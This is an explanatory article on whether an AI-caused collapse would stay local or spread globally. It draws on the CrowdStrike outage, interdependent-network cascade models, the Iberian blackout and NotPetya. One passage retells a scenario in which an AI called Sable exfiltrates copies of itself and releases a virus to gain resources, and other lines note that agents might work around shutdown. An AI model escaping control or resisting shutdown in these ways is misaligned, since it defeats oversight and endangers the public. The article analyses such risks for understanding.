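# Whether a societal collapse caused by AI would stay local or become global, and how outside authorities would respond

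## The question and the terms it depends on

Societal collapse is a rapid, lasting loss of the institutions and services on which most people in an area depend, including police, courts, power, water and food. Historians and archaeologists have long studied it in places such as the Roman Empire and the Maya cities. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a possible new cause because utilities, hospitals, banks and governments are handing parts of their work to AI systems, and people can use the same systems to do damage. No AI system has yet caused a collapse. If one did, the harm might stay in one place or spread, and much of the disagreement about how dangerous AI is comes from different expectations about which would happen.

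### One failure, told twice

In an invented case, the electricity and water companies in a city of a million people both let an AI system from the same supplier decide when to switch pumps and power lines on and off. One night the supplier sends out a faulty update that makes the system treat ordinary morning demand as a dangerous overload, and it cuts off one district after another. By noon most of the city has no running water, hospitals are on diesel generators, card payments fail and the phone network is running on backup batteries.

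In the first version, the neighboring city uses different software and has power to spare. Its engineers come to help the local crews work the switches by hand, the national government sends generators and water tankers, and the supplier withdraws the update. Power returns on the fourth day, and three weeks later only an inquiry and some lawsuits remain.

In the second version, the supplier has sold the same system in sixty countries, and all of them receive the update that night. Other countries never bought it, but they buy fuel, medicines and banking services from countries that did, and within days they run short too. Neighbouring countries need their engineers to operate their own switches, and no government has tankers to lend. Some cities restore power within a week. Others lack the parts or the staff and are still rationing water a year later, and in a few of those the police have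 stopped coming to work.

The stories differ on how far the harm spreads, whether anyone outside can and will intervene, and how long recovery takes. These are separate questions, and answering one does less to settle the others than it seems to. In the first story, the harm stopped spreading before any outsider arrived because the next city ran different software, but the taps stayed dry until help came. A fault could reach every country and still be over by evening if every utility had a manual switch and someone who knew how to use it. A fault in a single city could last for years if its large transformers burned out and nobody sent replacements.

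### What counts as collapse, and who counts as outside

Scholars define collapse in several ways. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter defines it as a rapid and significant loss of an established level of social and political complexity, such as specialised jobs, central administration, trade and the rule of law. Sabin Roman sets out this definition in *The Era of Global Risk* (2023), edited by Beard, Rees and colleagues. Jared Diamond, quoted in *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse* (2018), also counts a drastic fall in population, and he requires the loss to extend "over a considerable area, for an extended time". In *Climate change and the threat to civilization*, Steel, DesRoches and Mintz-Woo (2022) say a civilisation has collapsed when government can no longer maintain security, the rule of law and the supply of basic necessities such as food and water.

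That last test is the easiest to apply to a power cut. In the first version, the city is severely disrupted but doesn't collapse, because its government keeps working. In the second, some cities recover within a week, and only those with a year of water rationing and no police collapse. The definitions also differ on speed, which matters for AI. Steel and colleagues allow for a collapse that takes a century or more, while Tainter requires it to be fast. The working definition at the start of this section also requires speed, so a long decline counts as collapse only if it ends in a fast loss.

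Disruption is the broader word and covers harm of any severity. A local disruption stays within one organisation, city or country. A regional one affects several neighbouring or linked countries. Two countries an ocean apart count as part of the same region if their banks run on the same software. A global disruption reaches most of the world's population. These labels describe only how far a disruption spreads. The second telling is a global disruption that includes a handful of local collapses.

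Steel and colleagues use a different scale, which combines how far a collapse spreads with how severe it is. The lowest level is local collapse, in which civilisation elsewhere largely copes. The next is the "broken world", in which collapses are widespread and the surviving states function badly. The highest is global collapse, in which people have all but abandoned every large city, no working nation state remains and the world's population has fallen significantly. A week-long worldwide outage would be global on the first scale but would not count as any level of collapse on the second. People arguing about whether AI could cause a "global" disaster often switch between the two scales.

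Harm is self-limiting when it stops growing without a deliberate response. This can happen when each failure causes, on average, fewer than one further failure. If a hundred failures cause fifty more, those cause twenty-five more, and so on, the total levels off at around two hundred. Harm can also stop growing when its cause uses up what sustains it, as a fire uses up its fuel. Self-limiting harm can still be enormous, and the damage does not repair itself. Containment is deliberate action that stops harm from spreading further, whether or not anyone has removed the cause. Recovery is the return of a service, population or economy to its earlier level or, on a stricter test, to the path it would otherwise have followed.

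Outside authorities are governments and public bodies beyond the organisation or area where the harm began, including other countries and international bodies. Disaster law and policy already use this idea. The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), in its *Definition* of a disaster, notes that the effects may exceed what a community can manage with its own resources, so it may need help from neighbouring jurisdictions or at the national or international level. UNDRR calls a disaster small-scale if the affected community needs outside help, and large-scale if the help must be national or international. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), applies the same wording to AI. It defines an "AI disaster" as a serious AI incident that disrupts a community or society and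 may test or exceed its capacity to cope.

Which authorities count as outside depends on where the harm began. The city government is outside if the fault is within one company, and neighbouring countries are outside if the fault is within one country. A global disruption may leave no authority unaffected, so we need to consider how far a collapse would spread before asking who could help.

### Disruption, collapse, extinction and disempowerment

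Writers on AI risk also use "catastrophe" for outcomes that have little in common. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish extinction, civilisational collapse and permanent disempowerment. Extinction means that no humans remain alive, so a disaster that killed billions but left survivors would not count. Civilisational collapse leaves people alive but without much of their organisation, industry and technology. Society may recover from it, even if recovery takes generations. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity loses any meaningful influence over its future and any realistic way to regain it. This could happen even in a rich, peaceful world where services never failed.

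Evidence for one of these outcomes is not evidence for the next, because each requires an additional mechanism. A city-wide outage shows that an AI fault can stop the pumps. To show that such a fault could cause collapse, someone would also have to explain why repair crews, spare parts and government would all fail for a long time. For extinction, whatever destroyed the institutions would also have to reach everyone who survived their loss, including scattered populations that depend far less than city-dwellers on electricity and payment systems. Even fifty years without recovery would not show that a loss is permanent, because permanence requires a reason why the society could never recover.

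Sienicki and Sienicki put the relation into a formula:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

Here C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused by AI, E is any of the permanent outcomes (extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment), and Q is the chance of avoiding all of them once C has happened. They give no numbers, but as an invented example, a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 99 per cent chance of avoiding a permanent outcome afterwards would give a first term of 0.1 per cent. Two people who agree on the chance of catastrophe could still differ a hundredfold on the chance of extinction because they disagree about Q. The last term covers routes without a catastrophe, such as gradual disempowerment, so evidence about power cuts does not bear on it.

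At the lower end, the law already separates serious harm from ordinary mishaps, at a level far below collapse. California's SB 53, which covers the most advanced AI models, sets thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in property damage, according to *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026). The events in the first telling might well cross these thresholds.

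Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. It could lead to any of the outcomes above. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found that existing definitions differ even on whether people could regain control. They propose three grades, based on how many people suffer, how badly, and how hard it is to interrupt the harm. "Deviation" is harmful but fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control causes the most severe and permanent harm possible, and their example is human extinction. Most useful questions about outside help concern the bounded grade, because a deviation would need little help and nobody would be left to provide it after extinction.

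### Where the harm could start

An accident in a shared system, like the faulty update, can disable many users at once. People can also misuse AI deliberately, for instance to attack the computer networks of hospitals and power companies. AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, can take harmful actions that nobody authorised. Somebody could cause an epidemic by using AI to help make or alter a pathogen. Institutions can also become dependent on AI slowly, with no starting date, as they hand over one decision after another until their staff can no longer do the work themselves or overrule the system that does it.

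The causes matter because they stop in different ways. A faulty update does no further damage once engineers have removed it and repaired what it broke. A pathogen keeps spreading after its maker is in prison, and a capable agent might work around attempts to shut it down. Several causes may also act together. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, gives his personal view in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). He guesses that if advanced AI turns out badly, it will be through a "hot mess" of many contributing factors, with no single event to blame.

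### Two expectations

One camp expects distance, diversity and institutions to confine the harm. The invented city suffered less because its neighbour was a separate place with its own software and a working government, and most real places have neighbours like that. History gives this camp some support. Roman points out that the societies in the standard list of collapses had typically survived many earlier earthquakes, invasions and shortages, and had often grown more complex in response. Catastrophes, he writes, "rarely have the geographical reach to lead to widespread collapse", and he doubts that even a solar flare or a series of volcanic eruptions would bring down the whole modern world. Barak expects AI to help cyber defenders more than attackers in the end, since it could give a small hospital the round-the-clock security staff it cannot now afford. He grants, though, that attackers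 may adopt the new tools sooner. He also cites the COVID-19 stay-at-home orders as proof that governments can take radical steps when they have to.

Others expect shared technology, speed or an intelligent adversary to defeat those barriers. The astronomer Martin Rees, in his preface to the book that includes Roman's chapter, writes that the world is now so interconnected that "a disaster in one region will cascade globally". Sienicki and Sienicki argue more carefully that electricity supports communications, communications support emergency services, and a failure in one can leave the people who would have repaired another unable to work. Safeguards that look separate may all rest on the same network or supplier, so the number of safeguards is a poor measure of protection. Speed makes this worse, because software can reach every customer before officials first meet.

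An intelligent adversary is a different kind of worry because it would adapt to the barriers it met. Barak retells the best-known example, from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI called Sable smuggles out copies of itself and then creates a virus, so that people desperate for a cure give it computing power and physical resources. Sable thus gains power through the emergency response, which the first camp counts as a barrier. Barak finds it more realistic that people would lose control gradually, across several generations of AI systems. He argues that the failures of current models stay related to the tasks they were given. He expects warning signs before that changed, but he does not rule out the change.

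Rees's sentence is too strong. Steel and colleagues discuss the Syrian civil war, which some researchers have linked to drought and climate change, as a possible local collapse. They connect the arrival of refugees with the rise of right-wing populism in Europe, but no European state collapsed. Harm can spread far while becoming less severe. Roman's history also has a weakness, because past societies such as the Maya and the Romans did not share software suppliers, as modern societies do. He partly concedes this when he says that the real concern about modern society is its fragility rather than the size of any particular shock.

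The main question is whether the barriers meant to contain a collapse would fail along with the systems around them. For shared technology, researchers could check this by finding out how many utilities depend on one supplier and how many can still run by hand. Nobody can yet check it for an intelligent adversary, because the answer depends on abilities that no AI system has shown so far.

### What there is to go on

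There is no AI-caused collapse to study, so claims about one have to rely on evidence from other events. Most of that evidence comes from history, including how long recovery took after disasters, wars and pandemics, and whether neighbours decided to help or stay away. But those events had different causes and were mostly smaller. Steel and colleagues note that the collapses historians and archaeologists have studied were local, which makes any account of how local collapses might grow into a global one "somewhat speculative".

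Actual AI incidents are closer in kind but much milder. Gomez and colleagues took ten of them, with invented variations, and asked which would call for an international response. By their criteria, five required international coordination, two warranted an alert, and three could be handled nationally. The five included a state-sponsored espionage campaign that used AI and a flood of non-consensual sexual deepfakes that peaked at about 6,700 images an hour. Harm from AI plainly can cross borders fast. But none of the ten involved the breakdown of a city's services, and no incident of 2026 has amounted to a collapse, so these cases provide a fair amount of evidence about how far the harm can spread but almost none about how badly it could damage a society.

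Computer models can show how failures might spread between interdependent networks, but only if the modeller has the real connections right, which is hard to know. Tabletop exercises, in which officials play their own roles in an invented crisis, show what those officials think they would do, but not whether it would work. Scenarios are the weakest evidence, though they are often the only evidence available for the worst outcomes. Stix and colleagues gathered twelve concrete loss-of-control scenarios from the literature and plotted them by severity and persistence, using economic damage as a stand-in for both, on scales they call arbitrary. They did not estimate how likely any of the twelve is.

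## Failures that start in many places at once

In the second version of the city's story, the same fault struck sixty countries in one night because they had all bought the same system. No failure spread from one country to another. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which many separate systems fail at the same time because they share a component, supplier or model. Such a failure can reach its full extent in the first minute, while a cascading failure takes time to spread from one system to the next.

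The number of places where harm starts therefore matters as much as how easily it spreads. Self-limiting harm that starts with N failures levels off at a total of N / (1 − r), where r is the average number of further failures that each one causes. If r is 0.5, a million initial failures lead to a total of two million. A single initial failure would lead to a total of one million only if r were 0.999999. So self-limiting harm can still disrupt dozens of countries if it starts in all of them.

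### From a shared part to a shared failure

A flaw in a shared component causes a simultaneous failure only if something triggers the flaw in every copy at about the same time, the component's failure stops the systems around it, and users have nothing to switch to.

A faulty update can cause failures in many places at once, because a supplier can change the software on all its customers' computers over the internet, often without anyone at the customer approving the change. A cloud provider rents out computers in its data centres, so when a centre goes down, every customer's programs there stop. A shared AI model can fail in either way. Many products send their users' requests to one model on the supplier's computers, so they all stop working if that service stops. If the supplier makes a bad change to the model, they all start giving worse answers, which is harder to notice because nothing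 crashes.

Suppose ten hospitals each lose their computer system on 1 per cent of days. They could run ten independent systems or share one. They could also run mostly separate systems with some common parts, so that a tenth of each hospital's failures come from a fault that hits all ten.

| Arrangement | Hospital-days lost per year | Days per year with at least one hospital down | Days per year with all ten down |
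|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent systems | 36.5 | 35 | practically none (one day in 100 billion billion) |
| A tenth of failures shared | 36.5 | 32 | 0.4 (one day in about three years) |
| One shared system | 36.5 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

The average loss is the same in each case. If one hospital is down, ambulances can drive to the other nine, but if all ten are down, they have nowhere to go. The middle row matters most in practice because few systems are completely independent. Even a small shared part makes a total failure likely enough that a hospital manager should expect to see one during a career.

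Sharing a supplier can still be the better choice. If small suppliers' systems failed on 5 per cent of days and the big supplier's on 1 per cent, ten hospitals with separate small suppliers would lose about 180 hospital-days a year, compared with 36.5 if they all used the big one. They would avoid days when all ten stop at once, but each hospital's system would fail five times as often.

### The CrowdStrike update of 19 July 2024

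CrowdStrike is an American cybersecurity company whose Falcon software watches computers for signs of attack. Falcon uses some machine learning, but the faulty file was ordinary configuration data, so this was not an AI failure. The incident still shows that an update channel can carry a fault to customers all over the world.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a mismatch in a feature the company added to its Falcon software in February 2024. The feature's definition listed 21 items to check, but Falcon supplied only 20. This did no harm for five months because every rule CrowdStrike sent out accepted any value for the 21st item. On 19 July the company sent a rule that required a particular value for that item, and Falcon crashed when it tried to read the missing value. Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, so the whole computer crashed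 with it, and many machines crashed again whenever they restarted.

Several seemingly separate layers of testing had missed the mismatch because none checked whether the 21st item was there. The test cases had a wildcard in the 21st place, and the program that checked new rules before release was written to expect all 21 items.

CrowdStrike released new versions of Falcon itself in stages, starting with its own staff, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. Neither protection applied to the rapid updates that carried detection rules. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the company sent out the faulty file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later.

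In that time it disabled about 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1 per cent of the total, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), which gives the figure as an estimate. The damage was out of proportion to that share because CrowdStrike's customers were large organisations running critical services. *IT Disruptions from CrowdStrike's Update* (Cho, Humphreys and colleagues, 2024), a briefing for the US Congress, cites the company's claim that 298 of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, used its software.

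AFP's *Global IT outage* (2024) lists disruption on the same day from Japan to the United States. Delta, United and American Airlines grounded their planes, Berlin's airport halted traffic, Zurich stopped landings, and every airport in Spain had problems. Banks in Australia, Ukraine and Turkey reported faults. In Britain, Sky News briefly went off the air, most family doctors' practices had trouble with appointments and patient records, and the government convened its emergency committee. A Dutch hospital closed its emergency department. The Center for Internet Security's *Monitoring and Support During the CrowdStrike Falcon Outage* records that the outage also reached 911 call centres in the United States.

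The most careful measurements come from American hospitals. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) drew on scans of hospitals' internet-facing systems that the researchers were already running to detect ransomware attacks. Of 2,232 hospitals with usable data, 759 (34 per cent) had a disruption that coincided with the update. The researchers examined 1,098 disrupted services and judged that 239 were directly related to patient care, including fetal monitoring and access to medical scans. They could tell that systems had stopped responding, but not whether patients were harmed or whether staff had found a way around the problem.

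The outage did not affect Mac and Linux computers, or Windows machines that were switched off or offline during the 78 minutes. BBC's *How China swerved worst of global tech meltdown* explains that China had little trouble because few organisations there use CrowdStrike, Chinese firms supply most of the cloud services, and a local partner runs Microsoft's services separately from the rest of the world. Complaints from China were mainly about foreign businesses such as international hotel chains. Even so, the outage disrupted dozens of industries in dozens of countries, and Tully and colleagues describe its impact as global.

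Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it, but did not fix those already crashing. Some recovered after repeated restarts. Many others needed a technician at the keyboard, and where companies had encrypted their disks, the technician also had to type a 48-digit key for each machine. Some companies had stored those keys on servers that had crashed too. CrowdStrike introduced automated repair methods on 22 July. By 24 July more than 97 per cent of the usual number of Windows machines were online, and by 29 July about 99 per cent, which is within normal weekly variation.

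Recovery times varied widely because of differences in the customers' own systems and staffing. Of the hospital services that Tully and colleagues timed, 58 per cent were back within six hours, while 8 per cent were out for more than two days. Most airlines recovered over the weekend, but Delta did not. On the Monday it still accounted for about two thirds of all flight cancellations worldwide, according to Cho and colleagues.

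The most quoted estimate of losses from the CrowdStrike outage is $5.4 billion, from Parametrix's *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024). It covers only direct losses to Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft. The true total was surely higher, since the estimate leaves out smaller firms, other countries and knock-on losses. Parametrix found that the outage disrupted about a quarter of the Fortune 500, including every airline on the list, with the largest losses in health care ($1.94 billion) and banking ($1.15 billion). These figures come from a model published within days by Parametrix, which sells insurance against such outages. The model's average loss per airline was $143 million, but Fortune (2024) reported that Delta put its own cost at $500 million.

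Still, $5.4 billion is about 0.03 per cent of those companies' yearly revenue, or less than three hours' worth. Estimates of insurers' payouts ranged from $300 million to $1.5 billion. CyberCube, a risk analytics firm, said the outage did "not come close" to the disasters for which leading insurers hold capital.

### How concentrated AI and cloud supply are

The usual evidence that AI could fail in many places at once is that few companies supply it. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, write that a few frontier models and datasets dominate. They take this point from earlier work and are writing about environmental harm, so it is little help in estimating how many hospitals or power companies would stop working if one model failed.

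Market share would not show how much disruption a model's failure would cause. CrowdStrike's update hit under 1 per cent of Windows machines and, by one broker's estimate, fewer than 1 per cent of companies with cyber insurance, yet it disrupted a third of the American hospitals in the study. Conversely, an AI model with hundreds of millions of users could fail for a day and cause little disruption if most of them used it to draft emails. The disruption depends on how much of each essential service would stop and how long that service could manage without the model. This is hard to find out, because a hospital may not know which model is inside the product it bought, and two competing products may use the same one. Rival models may also run in the same cloud provider's data centres.

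Some data are available for cloud services. Parametrix monitors about 6,000 technology companies, of which roughly 300 report an interruption on a normal working day. On the day of the CrowdStrike outage, 700 did, and some earlier incidents had pushed the number above 1,000. CrowdStrike's update hit health care companies hard, but they are less exposed to failures at the big cloud providers. Because failures in different shared components affect different organizations, the effects of one outage don't reliably predict those of the next. As hospitals and utilities move more of their work to AI services in the cloud, there could be more overlap between the organizations affected by these two kinds of failure.

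The Congressional Research Service's *CrowdStrike IT Outage* warns that more public safety agencies may rely on outside suppliers for security as their systems shift to internet-based technology. It suggests that these agencies invest in backup systems.

### Different models, same mistakes

Buying from different suppliers protects against a shared outage but may not protect against shared errors. Thomas (2026) gives the popular version of this worry in the magazine essay *Where will AI strike first?*, writing that trading systems learn from the same data, so they "think alike" and might all sell at once.

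If two models each get 10 per cent of cases wrong and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1 per cent of cases. A hospital could use one to check the other and catch nine errors in ten. If they fail on exactly the same cases, both will be wrong on 10 per cent, and the check would catch no errors.

Real models fall somewhere in between. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 of them in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design were more alike. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies, which suggests that choosing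 the best model from each of several suppliers gives less independence than it appears to.

That is good evidence against relying on a second model as a safeguard, but much weaker evidence for simultaneous collapse. Two models with the same blind spots don't go offline together, and ten hospitals using them will meet the hard cases on different days because they treat different patients. Shared errors cause simultaneous failures only when something presents the same hard case to everyone at once. Sudden financial news could do that to trading systems. In Thomas's other example, an overnight update makes identical self-driving cars across a continent misread a common road situation. Those failures would also be simultaneous, because cars everywhere would meet that situation the next morning.

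### Would shared AI make a failure global?

When many places rely on the same AI, a failure is more likely to start in several of them at once. Whether it becomes global or lasts depends on other factors, and the CrowdStrike outage gives a fair idea of how much each one matters.

Differences in software did much to limit the Falcon failure, since versions older than 7.11 and machines that didn't run Windows were not vulnerable. AI customers have some of the same variety, because many suppliers let them stay on a specific version of a model while others move to the new one. That variety disappears if a supplier retires old versions or changes a safety filter for everyone at once.

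Staged updates could have helped more. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1 per cent of the machines first and waited an hour, it would have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. The company has since added staged release for these updates and given customers more control over when they install them. But staging only catches faults that appear quickly. The mismatch behind the outage had reached customers months earlier, and any trial that ended before July would have missed it. An AI model that goes wrong only in a rare situation, such as a heatwave, could likewise pass every stage and then fail everywhere the heatwave reached. Staging also delays protection, which matters when the update is meant to stop an attack already under way.

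Many services kept running, though slowly, because staff did the work by hand. Airlines at Singapore's Changi airport and in Vienna and Budapest checked passengers in manually. This works for hours or days, and only while enough staff know how to do it. An organisation that has let an AI system do a job for ten years may have no paper forms and no staff who can do the job without the system.

A single supplier can also be an advantage, because one fix can reach every customer. If an AI model runs on the supplier's own computers, repair could be faster than it was for CrowdStrike, because going back to the old version would restore the service for everyone without anyone visiting customers' machines. That would not undo what the model had already done, and somebody would still have to repair any pumps or transformers it had damaged, one by one.

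A central fix also works only if the supplier still controls the update channel. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) describes how attackers breached several federal networks through SolarWinds Orion, a widely used network management program. An attacker inside such a channel would have no reason to withdraw a harmful file after 78 minutes, as CrowdStrike did with its faulty update. Hospital disruptions can last much longer when an attack causes them. The median CrowdStrike outage lasted about five hours among the hospital organisations that Tully and colleagues tracked through their patient-record connections. Hospitals forced onto backup procedures by a successful cyberattack use them for more than 24 days on average, according to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*.

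## How a local failure spreads, and what stops it

How far a local failure spreads depends mostly on R, the average number of further failures that each failure causes. For a single first failure, the earlier formula gives a total of 1/(1 − R) failures, which is 5 at R = 0.8 and 20 at R = 0.95. At R = 1 or above, the formula sets no limit on the total, and failures continue until something lowers R or there is nothing left to fail.

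Small differences in R matter a great deal when R is close to 1. Raising R from 0.8 to 0.9 adds five failures to the average total, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.98 adds forty. Two engineers who nearly agree on how tightly a city's services are connected can therefore predict disasters of very different sizes.

Chance also affects how far a failure spreads. Suppose the number of further failures each one causes varies randomly around the average, following the Poisson distribution that statisticians use for counts of independent events. At R = 0.95, about 39 per cent of first failures then cause no others, and a few long chains account for most of the failures. Even at R = 1.5, a chain that starts with one failure dies out by itself about 42 per cent of the time. A handful of incidents that died out is therefore weak evidence that the next one will.

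R depends on what the systems need from each other. In a 2001 article that became the standard reference on the subject, Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly distinguish four kinds of dependence. A water pump has a physical dependence on the power company because it needs electricity, and a cyber dependence if it needs data or commands from a computer elsewhere. A power cable and a water main under the same bridge have a geographic dependence, since one flood can disable both. Logical dependence works through people's decisions, prices or rules, as when drivers who have heard about a fuel shortage empty the petrol stations. Putting an AI system in control of the pump mainly adds a cyber dependence, which a diesel generator can't remove because it only supplies electricity.

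### Two networks that depend on each other

The simple formula assumes that R stays the same. In practice, each failure can leave the survivors with fewer alternatives, so that R rises as the damage grows. The best-known model of this is in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, a 2009 preprint by the physicists Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, later published in *Nature* in 2010.

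The model uses the example of a network of power stations and a network of computers that control them. Each station is paired at random with one computer, which controls the station and gets its electricity from it. The model then removes a random share of the stations, and the computers paired with them fail. Any station or computer that loses its connection to the main cluster of its own network also fails, and so does its partner in the other network, which may cut off more stations or computers there. The damage passes back and forth until a round causes no new failures.

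For networks whose links are placed at random, Gao, Buldyrev and colleagues (2010), in *Robustness of a Network of Networks*, put the result into one line. With two networks it reads:

P = p(1 − exp(−kP))²

Here p is the share of nodes left after the initial removal, k is the average number of links each node has within its own network, and P is the share still working when the cascade ends. A node has kP links to working nodes on average, so the chance that it has none is exp(−kP), and the chance that it has at least one is 1 − exp(−kP). This second probability is squared because the node needs such a link in its own network and its partner needs one in the other. For a single network, it is not squared. The result is multiplied by p because the node must also have survived the initial removal.

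Below a certain p, the only solution is P = 0, which means that nothing works. That threshold is 1/k for a single network and 2.4554/k for the coupled pair. With four links per node, a single network collapses once 75 per cent of its nodes have gone, and the pair collapses at about 39 per cent. Solving the formula for k = 4 shows how differently they get there:

| Nodes removed at the start | Still working, single network | Still working, coupled pair |
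|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 84% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

The single network declines gradually as damage increases. The pair does only slightly worse for a long time, but then one more per cent of damage takes it from 37 per cent to zero. An operator watching the early losses would have little warning of the collapse.

The collapse can also pause partway. In their 2010 review *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks*, Havlin, Araújo and colleagues show simulations of two networks of 128,000 nodes just below the threshold. The share of nodes still working levels off for many rounds, then drops suddenly to zero. If real infrastructure behaved like this, a lull would not be a good reason to withdraw emergency crews.

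Coupling two networks also reverses the effect of hubs, the few nodes with very many links. Hubs make a single network robust to random failures, because those failures rarely hit them. In a coupled pair, a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network, and it fails when that node fails. Buldyrev and colleagues found that coupled networks are more fragile when links are spread more unequally among the nodes. In a follow-up, *Robustness of a Tree-like Network of Interdependent Networks*, Gao, Buldyrev and colleagues (2011) found that coupled networks in which every node has the same number of links are far more robust than random ones.

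### How much of this carries over to real infrastructure

The sudden collapse depends on the assumption that every node needs a partner in the other network. Parshani and others relaxed this assumption, in work that Havlin and colleagues summarise. When 80 per cent of the nodes in each network depended on the other, the collapse was still abrupt. When 10 per cent did, it was gradual, much as in a single network. Their example of an independent node is a server with its own emergency power supply. So if enough nodes have batteries or generators, the network declines slowly instead of collapsing suddenly, which gives people time to act.

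Real dependence is probably weaker than the full model assumes. Gao and colleagues' formula extends to any number of networks if a higher power replaces the square. With four links per node, three fully coupled networks collapse after losing 23 per cent of their nodes, and five collapse after losing about 4 per cent. Six can't work even when undamaged. Havlin and colleagues open their review with a diagram of six infrastructures that depend on one another: oil, transport, electricity, gas, water and telecommunications. Those six usually work, so either they have many more than four internal links per node or, more plausibly, much of each can run for a while without the others.

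The model also leaves out time and repairs, so backup power has no effect unless it lasts forever, and an eight-hour battery makes no difference. Any node cut off from the main cluster counts as failed, although a real hospital could keep running on its own generator. These omissions make the model overstate the damage. Others make it understate the damage, above all the lack of any flow through the links. When a real power line fails, its load moves at once to other lines and may overload them, which can't happen in the model.

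Havlin and colleagues attribute Italy's nationwide blackout of 28 September 2003 to the coupling of power and communications. Their map, the standard illustration of such a cascade, shows a simulation in which one failed station brings down more than half the system. The map uses real locations, but the researchers assumed that each server drew its power from the nearest station. Sienicki and Sienicki, who cite the model in their account of how AI failures might spread, warn that applying it requires evidence about the actual dependencies and protective measures. Nobody has published that evidence for most cities.

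Three real cascades give some idea of how a local failure can spread, although AI caused none of them. One ran through a power grid, one through corporate computer networks and one through a financial market.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all electricity. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate, chaired by two engineers from countries the blackout had not affected. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) describes the outage as Europe's first blackout caused by too much voltage.

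Grid operators have to keep voltage within a certain range. High voltage can damage equipment, so power plants disconnect themselves above a set level. But many plants also hold the voltage down while they run, by absorbing reactive power. Each disconnection therefore raises the voltage for the remaining plants and causes some of them to disconnect too, with R well above 1 on that day.

The voltage had been varying noticeably since 10:30. Shortly after noon, the flow of power started to swing back and forth across the grid. The French and Spanish operators damped the swings with an agreed procedure, which also raised the voltage, though it was still within the permitted range. During the swings they had also switched off some shunt reactors, which lower the voltage, when the voltage fell too low. Staff had to reconnect these by hand. At 12:32 about 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity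 was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest.

At 12:32:57 generators supplying 355 megawatts disconnected in Granada. Nineteen seconds later generators supplying 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz, followed a second later by another 928 megawatts across five provinces. Together they had supplied about 8 per cent of the 25,638 megawatts Spain was using, based on the figure for lost load in the trade publication Digital Substation. By 12:33:19 the Iberian Peninsula had fallen out of step with the rest of the European grid. At 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco disconnected, 24 seconds after the first generators did. Digital Substation gives about 90 seconds for the whole cascade.

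Both countries had an automatic defence that cuts off some customers to keep supplying the others. It switched on but could not stop the blackout. Cutting off customers helps when there is too little power, but here the problem was high voltage. Disconnecting customers lightens the load on the lines, which pushes voltage up, so the defence did not address the problem and may have made it worse.

The blackout barely spread beyond Spain and Portugal. A small area of south-west France lost power very briefly, and ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* reports no significant disturbance anywhere else in Europe. Portugal lost power even though no generator there had disconnected before 12:33:18, because its grid's only land connections run through Spain.

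Ten minutes after the blackout in Spain and Portugal began, Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had restored power to its first substation, at Hernani near the French border, through the link with France. Hydroelectric plants and the connections to France and Morocco supplied the energy for the restart, according to *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* (2025), from ACER, the EU energy regulators' agency. Full restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

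The blackout fits the simple R model quite well and the two-network model badly. The failures spread through voltage inside one network, and the panel's account does not depend on a control computer losing power. The panel found no single root cause. The blackout required several weaknesses at once, including a narrow gap between the highest permitted voltage and the level at which plants disconnected, and solar and wind plants whose settings prevented them from responding to voltage.

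### NotPetya, 27 June 2017

NotPetya was destructive software that the American and British governments attributed to Russian military intelligence. The attackers hid it in the update system of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that much of Ukraine used for its taxes. So it began as a common-mode failure, like the CrowdStrike outage, but then it also spread by itself. It used stolen passwords and a known flaw in Windows to move from each infected computer to others on the same network, and it scrambled their disks beyond repair. Microsoft had issued a fix for the flaw three months earlier, but NotPetya could take passwords from one unpatched machine and use them to get into patched ones.

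Andy Greenberg's *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (Wired, 2018) is the most complete public account. It describes how the malware took down a large Ukrainian bank's network in 45 seconds. The same day, it hit ministries, hospitals, airports and power companies in Ukraine. It then spread abroad through the internal networks of companies with a Ukrainian office, including the drug maker Merck, the delivery firm TNT and the Danish shipping line Maersk. The White House later put the worldwide cost at about $10 billion.

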